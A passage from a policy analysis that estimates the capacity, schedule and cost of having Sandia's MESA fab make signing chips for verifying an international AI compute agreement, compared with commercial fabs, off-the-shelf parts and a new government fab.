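Longer working hours might provide some extra capacity. In 2015 the silicon fab ran 24 hours a day, five days a week. On that schedule, with the downtime recorded in 2023, each photolithography machine would have to print only about five layers an hour to process 1,000 wafers a year, so printing probably does not limit the fab to that number. Working weekends would add 40% to machine time, in theory enough for 400 more wafers a year without displacing any weapons chips. But technicians may need the weekends to repair old machines, and NNSA would have to find the extra staff.

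#### Rules for outside customers

Even with spare capacity, the fab could make chips for a verification programme only if the work did not hinder the Department of Energy's mission or compete with the private sector. NNSA could therefore refuse or postpone an order that threatened a weapons schedule. It would accept a prototype batch much more readily than a commitment to deliver chips every quarter for five years.

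The ban on competing with industry could be a bigger obstacle to volume production. SkyWater and other commercial foundries can make a simple signing chip, so the better argument for using a national laboratory is that the agreement requires a source under direct government control. Sanchez and Molley say MESA's role is to make microsystems that "cannot or should not be made in industry", and a verification chip could fall under "should not".

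Sanchez and Molley also list fairness of opportunity and avoiding organisational conflicts of interest among Sandia's main rules for outside work. A conflict could arise if Sandia advised American negotiators on the chip's specification and then received the order to make it. Another laboratory could write or review the specification to avoid this.

The simplest arrangement would be for a US agency to be the customer. The department also accepts nonfederal customers, which might include an international body, but such a body would probably face a longer review. Sandia offers to do all, some or none of the design, so a joint American-Chinese team could in principle bring its own finished layout.

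### How many accelerators there are

The table behind Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of accelerator deliveries. From 2022 to late 2025, they add up to about 20.7 million from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) later cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 deliveries from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, which lowers the total to about 19.6 million. After this correction, the five companies delivered about 7 million accelerators in the first three quarters of 2025, a rate of about 9.4 million a year.

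Nvidia's figures provide a partial check on Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation and 3 million Blackwell-generation accelerators by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* models these totals as 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined estimate is only about 2% below Nvidia's figure, but the split between generations is less accurate.

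Other makers are harder to count. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Sales* that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The counts include accelerators that customers have received but not yet installed, as well as those that owners have retired.

The best available guide to accelerator shipments in 2026 is the number of servers. The research firm DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to ship 2.37 million high-end AI servers in 2026, 56% more than in 2025, according to Newtalk's *2026年全球AI伺服器出貨 研調估突破250萬台* (2026). If accelerator shipments grew at the same rate, they would reach about 15 million in 2026. That would bring the total since 2022 to about 36 million, including a small allowance for late 2025, which Epoch AI's table only partly covers.

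The number of chips can grow much more slowly than their total computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). That was almost the same number as a year earlier, but with about 2.5 times the total computing power. The number of verification devices needed depends on the number of accelerators, so a given amount of computing can be covered with fewer devices when each accelerator is more powerful.

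Even so, demand could rise quickly. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecasts shipments of 4.65 million AI servers in 2027, nearly twice the 2026 figure. If the number of accelerators per server stayed the same, those servers would contain nearly 30 million accelerators.

### One device per accelerator, server, rack or link

The next table converts these counts into devices and, in brackets, the 8-inch wafers needed to make them. It uses the 60 mm² signing chip, which gives about 326 working dies per wafer. It also assumes that:

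- the parties keep 10% extra as spares;
- 5% of chips fail during packaging or final testing;
- inspectors destroy 60 chips from each delivery of up to 10,000;
- a site with 100,000 accelerators has ten links at its boundary, about three times as many as its estimated traffic would fill.

| One device per | One site with 100,000 accelerators | 15 million accelerators shipped in 2026 | 36 million shipped since 2022 |
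|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 100,000 (360 wafers) | 15 million (54,000 wafers) | 36 million (130,000 wafers) |
| Server of 8 | 12,500 (45 wafers) | 1.9 million (6,700 wafers) | 4.5 million (16,000 wafers) |
| Rack of 72 | 1,400 (6 wafers) | 210,000 (740 wafers) | 500,000 (1,800 wafers) |
| Boundary link | 10 (1 wafer) | 1,500 (6 wafers) | 3,600 (13 wafers) |

If Sandia allotted 10% of its capacity, or 100 wafers a year, a few weeks of that production would supply one device for every boundary link in the world. Smaller sites would increase the number of devices needed. If a typical site had only 10,000 accelerators but still needed ten links, covering the accelerators shipped in 2026 would take 15,000 devices, or about 54 wafers, which is still within a year's allotment.

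The same 100 wafers could supply one device per server at a large site in less than six months. Covering every rack shipped in 2026 would take more than seven years, by which time the owners would have replaced most of the accelerators. One device per accelerator is infeasible, because covering the 2026 shipments alone would take 54 years even if the fab made nothing else.

The table also understates how many devices an agreement would need if it relied on devices for each rack, because its rack figures are based on 72 accelerators per rack. Racks of that size dominate Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but many older accelerators sit in servers of eight, and Google and Amazon use their own layouts.

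If Sandia finished developing CMOS8, the signing chip would shrink to about 15 mm² at 180 nm, and almost 2,000 would fit on a wafer. At the same 70% yield, 100 wafers a year would provide about 139,000 working chips. Sandia could then equip the 2026 racks in about 21 months, including spares and samples.

Commercial fabs could handle much larger orders. One 60 mm² chip for every accelerator shipped in 2026 would take about 13% of the yearly wafer starts at SkyWater's Texas plant. A finer process would make the chip smaller and reduce that share. Infineon's supply agreement covers part of the plant's output, but the size of the order would still be realistic.

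Inspection would become the bottleneck in the largest programmes. At 60 samples per 10,000 chips, inspectors would destroy about 99,000 chips to cover one year's accelerators. Imaging each sample for 65 hours would take one microscope more than 700 years. Inspectors would therefore have to draw each set of samples from a much larger delivery, which is possible because the number of samples needed hardly depends on the delivery's size. A small pilot at a site with ten boundary devices would need about 75 chips, and inspectors would destroy 60 of them.

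Based on these numbers, Sandia seems suited to making boundary devices, pilots and a reserve stock. A planner should probably decide where the devices go before choosing a fab, because using one device per rack instead of one per accelerator cuts the order by a factor of 72, and Sandia could not plausibly increase its output by nearly that much.

### Ten years for a weapon

Sandia has historically taken about ten years to design and produce an ASIC before the first weapon containing it was ready, according to GAO. Research often began 10 to 15 years before the first weapon. Wafer processing accounts for a small part of that time. GAO's example ASIC took 26 weeks to go through 600 steps, or about 23 steps a week. Most steps take minutes or hours, so the wafers probably spent much of those 26 weeks waiting for a machine or for test results.

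Sandia National Laboratories reports that its silicon team had halved production cycles for CMOS7, CMOS8, photonic chips and ion traps by January 2025. If the improvement applied fully to the 26-week chip, its wafers would now take 13 weeks. Sandia does not give the actual cycle times, so a planner should allow for 13 to 26 weeks.

The team had also delivered 186 batches in a row on or ahead of schedule. At 25 wafers a batch and 1,000 wafers a year, that run would have lasted more than four and a half years. If it was shorter, either the batches are smaller or the fab now starts more wafers than it did in 2016. One of Sandia's photolithography machines was out of service for at least part of the run, so Sandia can keep to its own schedule when those machines are unreliable.

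#### Delays a verification chip could avoid

Designers spend much of the ten years meeting military requirements specific to each nuclear weapon and proving that the chip will survive a nuclear burst and work for decades. A data-centre chip could skip the nuclear tests and go through a much shorter reliability programme.

Preparing the fab for weapons production was also slow. Sandia began its readiness programme in July 2011 and did not start making wafers until October 2014. The work involved over 100 people and a checklist of 1,000 items. Verification chips would still need controlled production, because inspectors must know that every chip came from the agreed masks. But they could use many of the controls Sandia set up for weapons, and would not need certification for the nuclear stockpile.

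Sandia also makes many wafers early and stores them until a weapons programme needs them. The chips then go into subsystems, which go into larger assemblies. A verification device has far fewer parts to coordinate, so it could avoid most of this waiting.

Against these savings, the agreement would add time for the other government to review the design and examine samples.

### A calendar for the first chips

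The next table gives the estimated time from an agreed specification to the first chips that both governments have examined. It uses a wafer time of 13 to 26 weeks for the custom chip. The ViArray column assumes that Sandia already has part-finished wafers in storage. The other entries are estimates for a small, slow chip with an experienced design team, and they exclude any wait for a place in the weapons queue.

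| Stage | Fully custom chip | ViArray chip |
|---|---|---|
| Design and checking | 12–18 months | 3–6 months |
| Review by the other government | 3–6 months | 2–4 months |
| Masks | 1–2 months | 1 month |
| Wafer processing | 3–6 months | 1–2 months |
| Testing, burn-in and packaging | 2–3 months | 2–3 months |
| Imaging and comparing samples | 1–2 months | 1–2 months |
| **Total** | **22–37 months** | **10–18 months** |

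If work began in January 2027, ViArray chips could be examined and ready between November 2027 and July 2028, and custom chips between November 2028 and February 2030. An error found only in the finished silicon would add 7 to 13 months to the custom schedule, because engineers would have to repeat every stage from the masks onwards. The same error would add 5 to 8 months to the ViArray schedule.

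The review by the other government is the least certain entry. The three-month estimate depends on its engineers seeing the design as it develops and on both sides having already agreed how to settle objections. A review that started only after the design was complete, or that needed political approval for each disclosure, could easily take a year.

Once production began, Sandia could start one batch of 25 wafers each quarter using 10% of the fab's capacity. Each batch would provide about 8,200 working signing chips, or about 4,700 chips the size of Eiger. A site with 100,000 accelerators and one device per server needs about 14,600 working dies, which would take two batches of the signing chip or four of Eiger.

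These schedules are similar to the two to four years that Petrie and Aarne allow for a retrofitted flexHEG. They are far too slow for Cankaya's aim of deploying devices within weeks or months, unless governments prepare the chips in advance. A custom chip ordered in 2027 would go into accelerators that do not exist yet, so it should connect through a standard interface, such as the plug-in module that already manages many servers.

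### Shortcuts to the first parts

A shared wafer run is the cheapest way to get a few real chips. Each exposure of a photolithography machine prints a rectangle, which in a shared run holds designs from several customers. If the rectangle measured 20 by 20 mm, about 56 would fit on an 8-inch wafer. With one copy of the signing chip in each rectangle and a 70% yield, a wafer would provide about 39 working chips, and a batch of 25 wafers about 980. A batch dedicated to the signing chip would provide more than eight times as many.

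MESA has experience making chips for outside customers. One of its shared silicon photonics runs included designs for Columbia, Caltech and three other American universities, according to McCormick. MESA also offers its CMOS7 process to outside customers.

Sharing a wafer saves money but does not make the process faster, and a customer may have to wait until enough other designs are ready. Sharing could also complicate inspection, because Sandia could not let a foreign government examine the masks or take a whole wafer if another customer's design were secret. A verification programme would need either a run with only unclassified designs or a wafer to itself.

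ViArray saves time because Sandia can make the lower layers in advance. Weapons programmes already use a similar approach. Seven of the ten ASICs for the three weapons in the 2014 production series began as base wafers that Sandia customised later, according to Holmes. For a verification programme, engineers could store base wafers during negotiations and order the via masks once both sides had agreed on the rules.

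Inspectors could also start imaging the stored wafers while diplomats were still negotiating. But a ViArray chip is larger than a custom chip with the same functions, so each wafer provides fewer parts. For a long production run, engineers could begin with ViArray and move to a custom design later, although the other government would then have to review the chip again.

FPGAs could shorten the wait even more. A government with a stock of examined FPGAs could load a new circuit within days of finishing it. Reviewers would still have to check the circuit, and the device would need protection against anyone loading a different one. FPGAs from Sandia's own fab, however, will have to wait for CMOS8.

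In the meantime, engineers could use commercial FPGAs to test the signing chip's logic in a real server before ordering any masks, which would reduce the risk of a costly error in silicon. They could also give copies of the FPGA prototype to the other government's engineers, who could look for weaknesses without visiting a weapons laboratory.

The quickest plan would combine these methods. A design team could develop the logic on commercial FPGAs while Sandia made and stored 100 base wafers for Eiger. Those wafers would hold about 19,000 working chips, enough to put one device in every server at a site with 100,000 accelerators. The first chips could be ready about five to eight months after the order for the via masks, if an agreement adopted rules close to those the team had expected and the other government had already reviewed most of the design.

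## Estimating the cost

A planner has to estimate the price of Sandia's chips, because Sandia has no public price list and the literature on AI agreements offers little help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) criticises policy proposals that rely on hardware mechanisms without assessing whether engineers could build them or "at what cost".

The quickest way to estimate the cost per part is to divide MESA's budget by its output. GAO reported an estimated budget of $283 million for fiscal 2020 and output of about 300,000 parts in 2019, which gives roughly $940 a part. This is a poor guide to the price of a verification chip because the budget pays for much more than production.

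| Source of MESA's money, fiscal 2020 | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA infrastructure office | $78 million | Running and maintaining the buildings |
| NNSA weapons office | $71 million | Research, refurbishing production lines and making weapons chips |
| Other NNSA offices | $19 million | Unclear |
| Outside research sponsors, such as the Air Force | $36 million | Research and development |
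| Energy Department laboratory research fund | $28 million | Sandia scientists' own research |
| Air Force and Navy production orders | $17 million | Chips for the systems that deliver nuclear weapons |
| Other, including site-wide overhead charges | $34 million | Management and operations |

Excluding the outside research and the laboratory research fund lowers the average to about $730. Counting only the weapons office's money and the military production orders gives about $290, but that figure leaves out the cost of the buildings and still includes some research.

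The parts also differ too much for an average cost to be very informative. A single transistor from the MicroFab counts as one part, as does a silicon ASIC that took 600 processing steps. If the 300,000 parts were a running total and MESA delivered only about 40,000 a year, the average would be about $7,100 per part.

A better method is to choose one chip and add up the costs of designing, making, testing and installing it. The estimates below use the 100,000-gate signing chip, which would cover about 60 square millimetres at 350 nm.

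### Designing and qualifying the chip

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) models the cost of developing custom chips for data centres, using prices from late 2016. One of its designs, a chip for mining the cryptocurrency Litecoin, repeats a block of 96,700 gates. Engineers design the block only once, so the work is similar in size to the signing chip's. Developing the Litecoin chip at 180 nm would cost about $633,000. The paper's inputs imply that masks account for only $105,000 of this, while engineers' time on the circuit description accounts for about $240,000.

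This seems to contradict *Reducing the ASIC NRE*, in which Tekmos, a small ASIC vendor, calls masks the biggest part of the one-time charge. Khazraee and colleagues count all the engineering labour, including work on software and circuit boards, whereas a vendor's charge may leave out work that customers do themselves. A verification programme would have to pay for all of this labour.

The signing chip would cost much more than the mining chip because other people must be able to trust it. Engineers would have to document the design for a foreign government, check it independently and test how well the chip resists attack.

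| One-time cost | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Design and checking | 10 person-years at $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| Masks | One full set | $0.2 million |
| Package design and test equipment | One package type | $0.4 million |
| Reliability and security qualification | 6 person-years at $250,000 | $1.5 million |
| **Total** | | **$4.6 million** |

Ten person-years is the low end of Petrie and Aarne's range for their far more powerful guarantee processor. The salary figure, $250,000 a year for a hardware engineer, comes from *ASIC Costs*, a University of Cambridge teaching page.

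The mask estimate takes the $65,000 that Khazraee and colleagues give for a set at 250 nm, the oldest process they cover, adds 50% for price rises since 2016, and doubles the result because Sandia's wafers go through photolithography up to 44 times. Tekmos quoted $35,000 for 180 nm masks in 2016, a third of Khazraee and colleagues' figure for that process, but even an error that large would be tiny compared with the cost of design and qualification.

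### The price of a Sandia wafer

The Energy Department requires its laboratories to recover the full cost of work they do for other agencies. A verification programme would therefore have to pay for the silicon, chemicals and staff time that its wafers used, plus a share of the costs of running the fab. It would owe that share even if it used machines that would otherwise have stood idle.

Congress could avoid this charge by giving NNSA its own budget for verification chips. Sandia would then treat the work as part of its mission, not as an outside order. Taxpayers would still pay for the chips, but the agency responsible for the AI agreement would not have to fund them.

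It is unclear how much Sandia would charge per wafer. If the fab started 1,000 wafers a year and 100 people worked directly on silicon production at $250,000 each, labour alone would cost $25,000 per wafer. A high estimate is about $110,000 per wafer, which assumes that the silicon fab accounts for half of the $219 million left in MESA's budget after removing the two research items. The calculations below use $50,000.

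A commercial fab charges far less because it spreads its costs over many more wafers. Khazraee and colleagues give a 2016 price of $720 for an 8-inch wafer at 250 nm. Prices have risen since, and old processes are in demand. In January, the market research firm TrendForce reported that foundries were considering raising 8-inch wafer prices by 5% to 20% (*Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts*, 2026). In May, it expected the ten largest foundries to use nearly 90% of their 8-inch capacity over the year (*Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs*, 2026). Adding half to the 2016 price gives about $1,100 per wafer.

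A small customer might pay more when fabs are this busy. But even at the $5,000 per wafer listed on the Cambridge page, the silicon in each signing chip would cost only about $16, compared with about $160 at Sandia.

### The cost at three volumes

The next table adds up the costs for a chip made at Sandia. It assumes that:

- each 8-inch wafer provides about 310 good chips after packaging and final testing;
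- the smallest order is one batch of 25 wafers;
- testing, burn-in and packaging cost $50 a chip;
- the circuit board, with its battery and connector, costs $60;
- inspectors image 60 chips for each of the two smaller orders and 600 for the largest, at 65 hours a chip and $200 an hour.

| Cost per part at Sandia | 1,000 parts | 50,000 parts | 1 million parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time engineering | $4,600 | $92 | $5 |
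| Wafers | $1,250 | $162 | $161 |
| Testing, burn-in and packaging | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Imaging samples | $780 | $16 | $8 |
| Circuit board | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| **Total** | **$6,740** | **$380** | **$280** |

For a small order, the price per part depends mostly on how many parts the design cost is spread across. Imaging 60 chips for inspection would cost about $780,000, nearly four times as much as the masks. Once the order reaches 50,000 parts, wafers become the largest cost, and ordering more hardly lowers the price per part.

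Sandia could deliver 50,000 parts in about 20 months if it gave the programme 10% of its capacity. The million-part price is hypothetical because that order would take the entire fab more than three years.

The wafer price is the most important uncertainty. At 50,000 parts, a price of $25,000 a wafer would lower the total per part to about $300, and $110,000 would raise it to about $570. Moving to CMOS8 would reduce the total more than any likely discount on wafers. If a 180 nm CMOS8 wafer also cost $50,000, the smaller chip would lower the total to about $260 per part.

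#### Saving money on a small order

A shared wafer run would reduce the cost of 1,000 parts. According to Tekmos, customers typically buy space in squares of 5 by 5 mm. The signing chip is nearly 8 mm on a side, so it would need four squares, or a quarter of a 20 by 20 mm exposure. The programme would then pay about $360,000 instead of $1.45 million for masks and wafers at Sandia. A 25-wafer batch would provide almost 1,000 chips.

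Another technique puts three or four layers of the chip on each mask. Tekmos' *Explaining NRE* says this can save up to 75% of the mask cost but doubles the wafer cost. It would suit a small commercial order, where it would save up to $150,000 on masks and add only about $28,000 to the wafer cost. At Sandia, it would save the same amount on masks but add $1.25 million to the wafer cost.

Sandia's part-finished ViArray chips offer a larger saving. Ma and colleagues estimate that using them cuts the cost of design and masks to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual amount. If so, the one-time total would fall from $4.6 million to about $2.3 million. Even with the larger chip, 1,000 parts would cost about $4,960 each, roughly a quarter less than a fully custom Sandia chip.

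### Commercial and off-the-shelf alternatives

The next table compares Sandia with four alternatives. Its percentages show what one part would add to the price of a $55,000 accelerator.

| Source of the part | 1,000 parts | 50,000 parts | 1 million parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia, fully custom | $6,740 (12%) | $380 (0.7%) | $280 (0.5%) |
| Accredited commercial supplier, 350 nm | $6,550 (12%) | $230 (0.4%) | $110 (0.2%) |
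| Ordinary commercial fab, 350 nm | $5,480 (10%) | $190 (0.3%) | $90 (0.2%) |
| Off-the-shelf FPGA | $2,610 (5%) | $160 (0.3%) | $110 (0.2%) |
| Off-the-shelf secure microcontroller | $1,570 (3%) | $100 (0.2%) | $70 (0.1%) |

The ordinary commercial estimate uses the same design, die size and inspection as Sandia's, and assumes that wafers cost $1,100 each and that testing and packaging cost $15 a chip. Tekmos's 2016 price of $12.50 for a finished chip of 42.8 square millimetres provides a rough check. Adjusting that price for the larger die in this model and adding 50% for price rises gives about $26, compared with the model's $19.

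There is no public price list for accredited suppliers, so the estimate assumes that vetted staff and controlled handling triple the wafer price, double the cost of testing and packaging, and add $1 million to the one-time cost. If the actual increases are larger, Sandia's cost disadvantage would be smaller than estimated.

For off-the-shelf parts, the programme would write software or design a configuration for an existing chip. The estimates assume one-time costs of $1.5 million for a $5 microcontroller and $2.5 million for a $50 FPGA, plus the same circuit board. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect small development costs for hardware that monitors AI chips and limits the connections between them, because engineers could probably use existing technology with little modification.

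The cost estimates for off-the-shelf chips leave out imaging, because makers usually keep their layouts secret and inspectors would have no agreed design to compare the chips with. The lower price therefore comes with weaker evidence. Even buying the chips anonymously would not reveal a weakness that the maker had put into every copy.

An FPGA costs less than a custom chip for small orders because it needs no masks, layout or new package. At a million parts, the custom commercial chip is cheaper, since its design cost is only about $5 a part. The FPGA could still be worth the extra $20 or so if the rules were likely to change.

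### How much the device adds to an AI computer

Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that Nvidia will charge large cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin accelerator. A rack of 72 would cost about $7.8 million. Eight accelerators' share of the rack comes to about $870,000, so a $380 device for every eight would add 0.04% to the cost. One device per rack would add less than 0.1% even at Sandia's 1,000-part price.

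These prices are uncertain. Tom's Hardware also reports quotes of $5 million to $7 million for the same type of rack, and $2.8 million to $3.4 million for a rack from the earlier Blackwell generation. A $6,740 device would add about 0.24% to the price of a $2.8 million rack.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. At 50,000 parts, every option in the table costs less than 1% as much as a Rubin accelerator. At 1,000 parts, a custom chip for each accelerator would be acceptable only with strong political support, but a chip for each server or rack would still be affordable.

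The enclosure could cost more than the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting an existing enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years, or $0.5 million to $2.5 million at the same salary. If each sensing enclosure for a server then cost $1,000 to make, 50,000 of them would cost $1,010 to $1,050 each, including the adaptation. This is nearly three times the price of the Sandia device inside, and the enclosure would cost the same whichever fab made the chip.

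The full flexHEG system would also cost much more to develop. Petrie and Aarne outline an effort costing $10 million to $100 million. Spread over 50,000 devices, that would add $200 to $2,000 to the cost of each, excluding manufacturing costs. The slow signing chip is cheap partly because other equipment handles the hardest measurements.

Adding separate devices would also cost far less than replacing accelerators that lack the right security features. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding 4 million commercially made signing devices at $90 each would cost about $360 million, or 0.3% as much. But the signing chip does far less than a secure accelerator could, so the $360 million would cover retrofitting only one function and would not provide the same security.

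Building the function into future accelerators could be cheaper if the makers cooperated. Ansari describes a proposal to scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across an accelerator, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

The total cost also depends on how much computing the agreement covers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that enforcement becomes more expensive as the limit on computing falls, because more actors could then break the agreement. Covering smaller sites would require more devices and more inspectors, even if each chip became slightly cheaper.

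### What a new government fab would cost

If Sandia's fab is too small, a government could build another. NNSA considered doing so for most of the 2010s, and its records provide a rough cost estimate.

In 2012 Sandia proposed a new fab called the Center for Heterogeneous Integration, Packaging, and Processes, or CHIP2. It would have cost an estimated $2.5 billion and taken 14 years to design and build. NNSA would also have had to keep the old fab running in the meantime.

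The Aerospace Corporation compared CHIP2 with other options in two studies in 2014 and ranked it at or near the top, but did not find it clearly better than the rest. Early in 2015, NNSA's head of defence programmes recommended pursuing it anyway. The plan became the Trusted Microsystems Capability project. The Energy Department's rules required NNSA to define the need in neutral terms and compare ways of meeting it.

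A team of 19 specialists, mostly from other agencies and research centres, considered 21 alternatives and visited 11 sites. Its report in January 2018 did not favour CHIP2, because the fab would cost too much to build and run and would take too long to finish. The team preferred two other options:

- NNSA could use one of the three existing government-owned fabs outside Sandia.
- NNSA could share a new state-of-the-art fab with the Defense Department, at least one intelligence agency and a commercial company. Developing and building it would cost $350 million to $1.2 billion, and NNSA would also pay to equip its own part of the production process.

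Neither went ahead. The shared fab depended on the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies paying for construction, and by January 2018 they had said they were no longer interested. The Aerospace Corporation also found that the existing fab could last until 2040, which removed the main reason to replace it. In November, NNSA told Congress that it was no longer seeking money for the project.

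NNSA's current replacement plan, the Microelectronic Components Capability, has no published cost.

Dividing the earlier estimates by a possible output shows why a verification programme alone could not justify a new fab. The table spreads construction costs over 20 years and leaves out interest, operating costs and NNSA's equipment for the shared fab.

| New fab | Construction cost per chip at 50,000 chips a year | At 1 million chips a year |
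|---|---|---|
| CHIP2, $2.5 billion | $2,500 | $125 |
| Shared fab, $350 million to $1.2 billion | $350–$1,200 | $18–$60 |

At a million chips a year, building CHIP2 would cost more per chip than buying the finished device from a commercial fab. A shared fab would be more reasonable, but only if other customers paid for most of it. Time is an even bigger obstacle, since a 14-year project started in 2027 would finish in 2041.

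The real cost could also be higher. NNSA officials told GAO that their early estimates for large projects are often too optimistic. Between 2023 and 2025, the estimate for one NNSA project to build equipment for nuclear experiments rose from $1.8 billion to more than $2.2 billion. A similar increase would raise the estimate for CHIP2 to about $3.1 billion.

### When a government fab is worth the price

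On cost alone, Sandia can compete only for small orders of custom chips. If it started from its part-finished ViArray chips, it would be cheaper than having an ordinary commercial fab make a fully custom chip for orders of up to about 6,000 parts. That limit would rise to roughly 10,000 if Sandia's wafers cost $25,000 each, but at $110,000 Sandia would be more expensive at any volume. A commercial maker of part-finished chips might match ViArray's savings, and off-the-shelf parts would be cheaper in every case.

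For 50,000 parts, a fully custom Sandia order would cost about $7.5 million more than one from an accredited supplier. With one device for every eight accelerators, the order would cover 400,000 accelerators worth about $22 billion, so the premium would be about 0.03% of their price. That difference is too small to rule out Sandia if the US government has a good reason to use it.

The premium would buy the US government direct control of the fab, so no company could sell it, drop the manufacturing process because it was unprofitable, or give another customer priority. But NNSA could still delay the order to protect its weapons work, and accredited suppliers already offer vetted staff and controlled handling.

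The $7.5 million premium for a government-owned fab would not earn another government's trust. Spending that money on imaging more than 500 additional chips would probably do more to reassure a rival.
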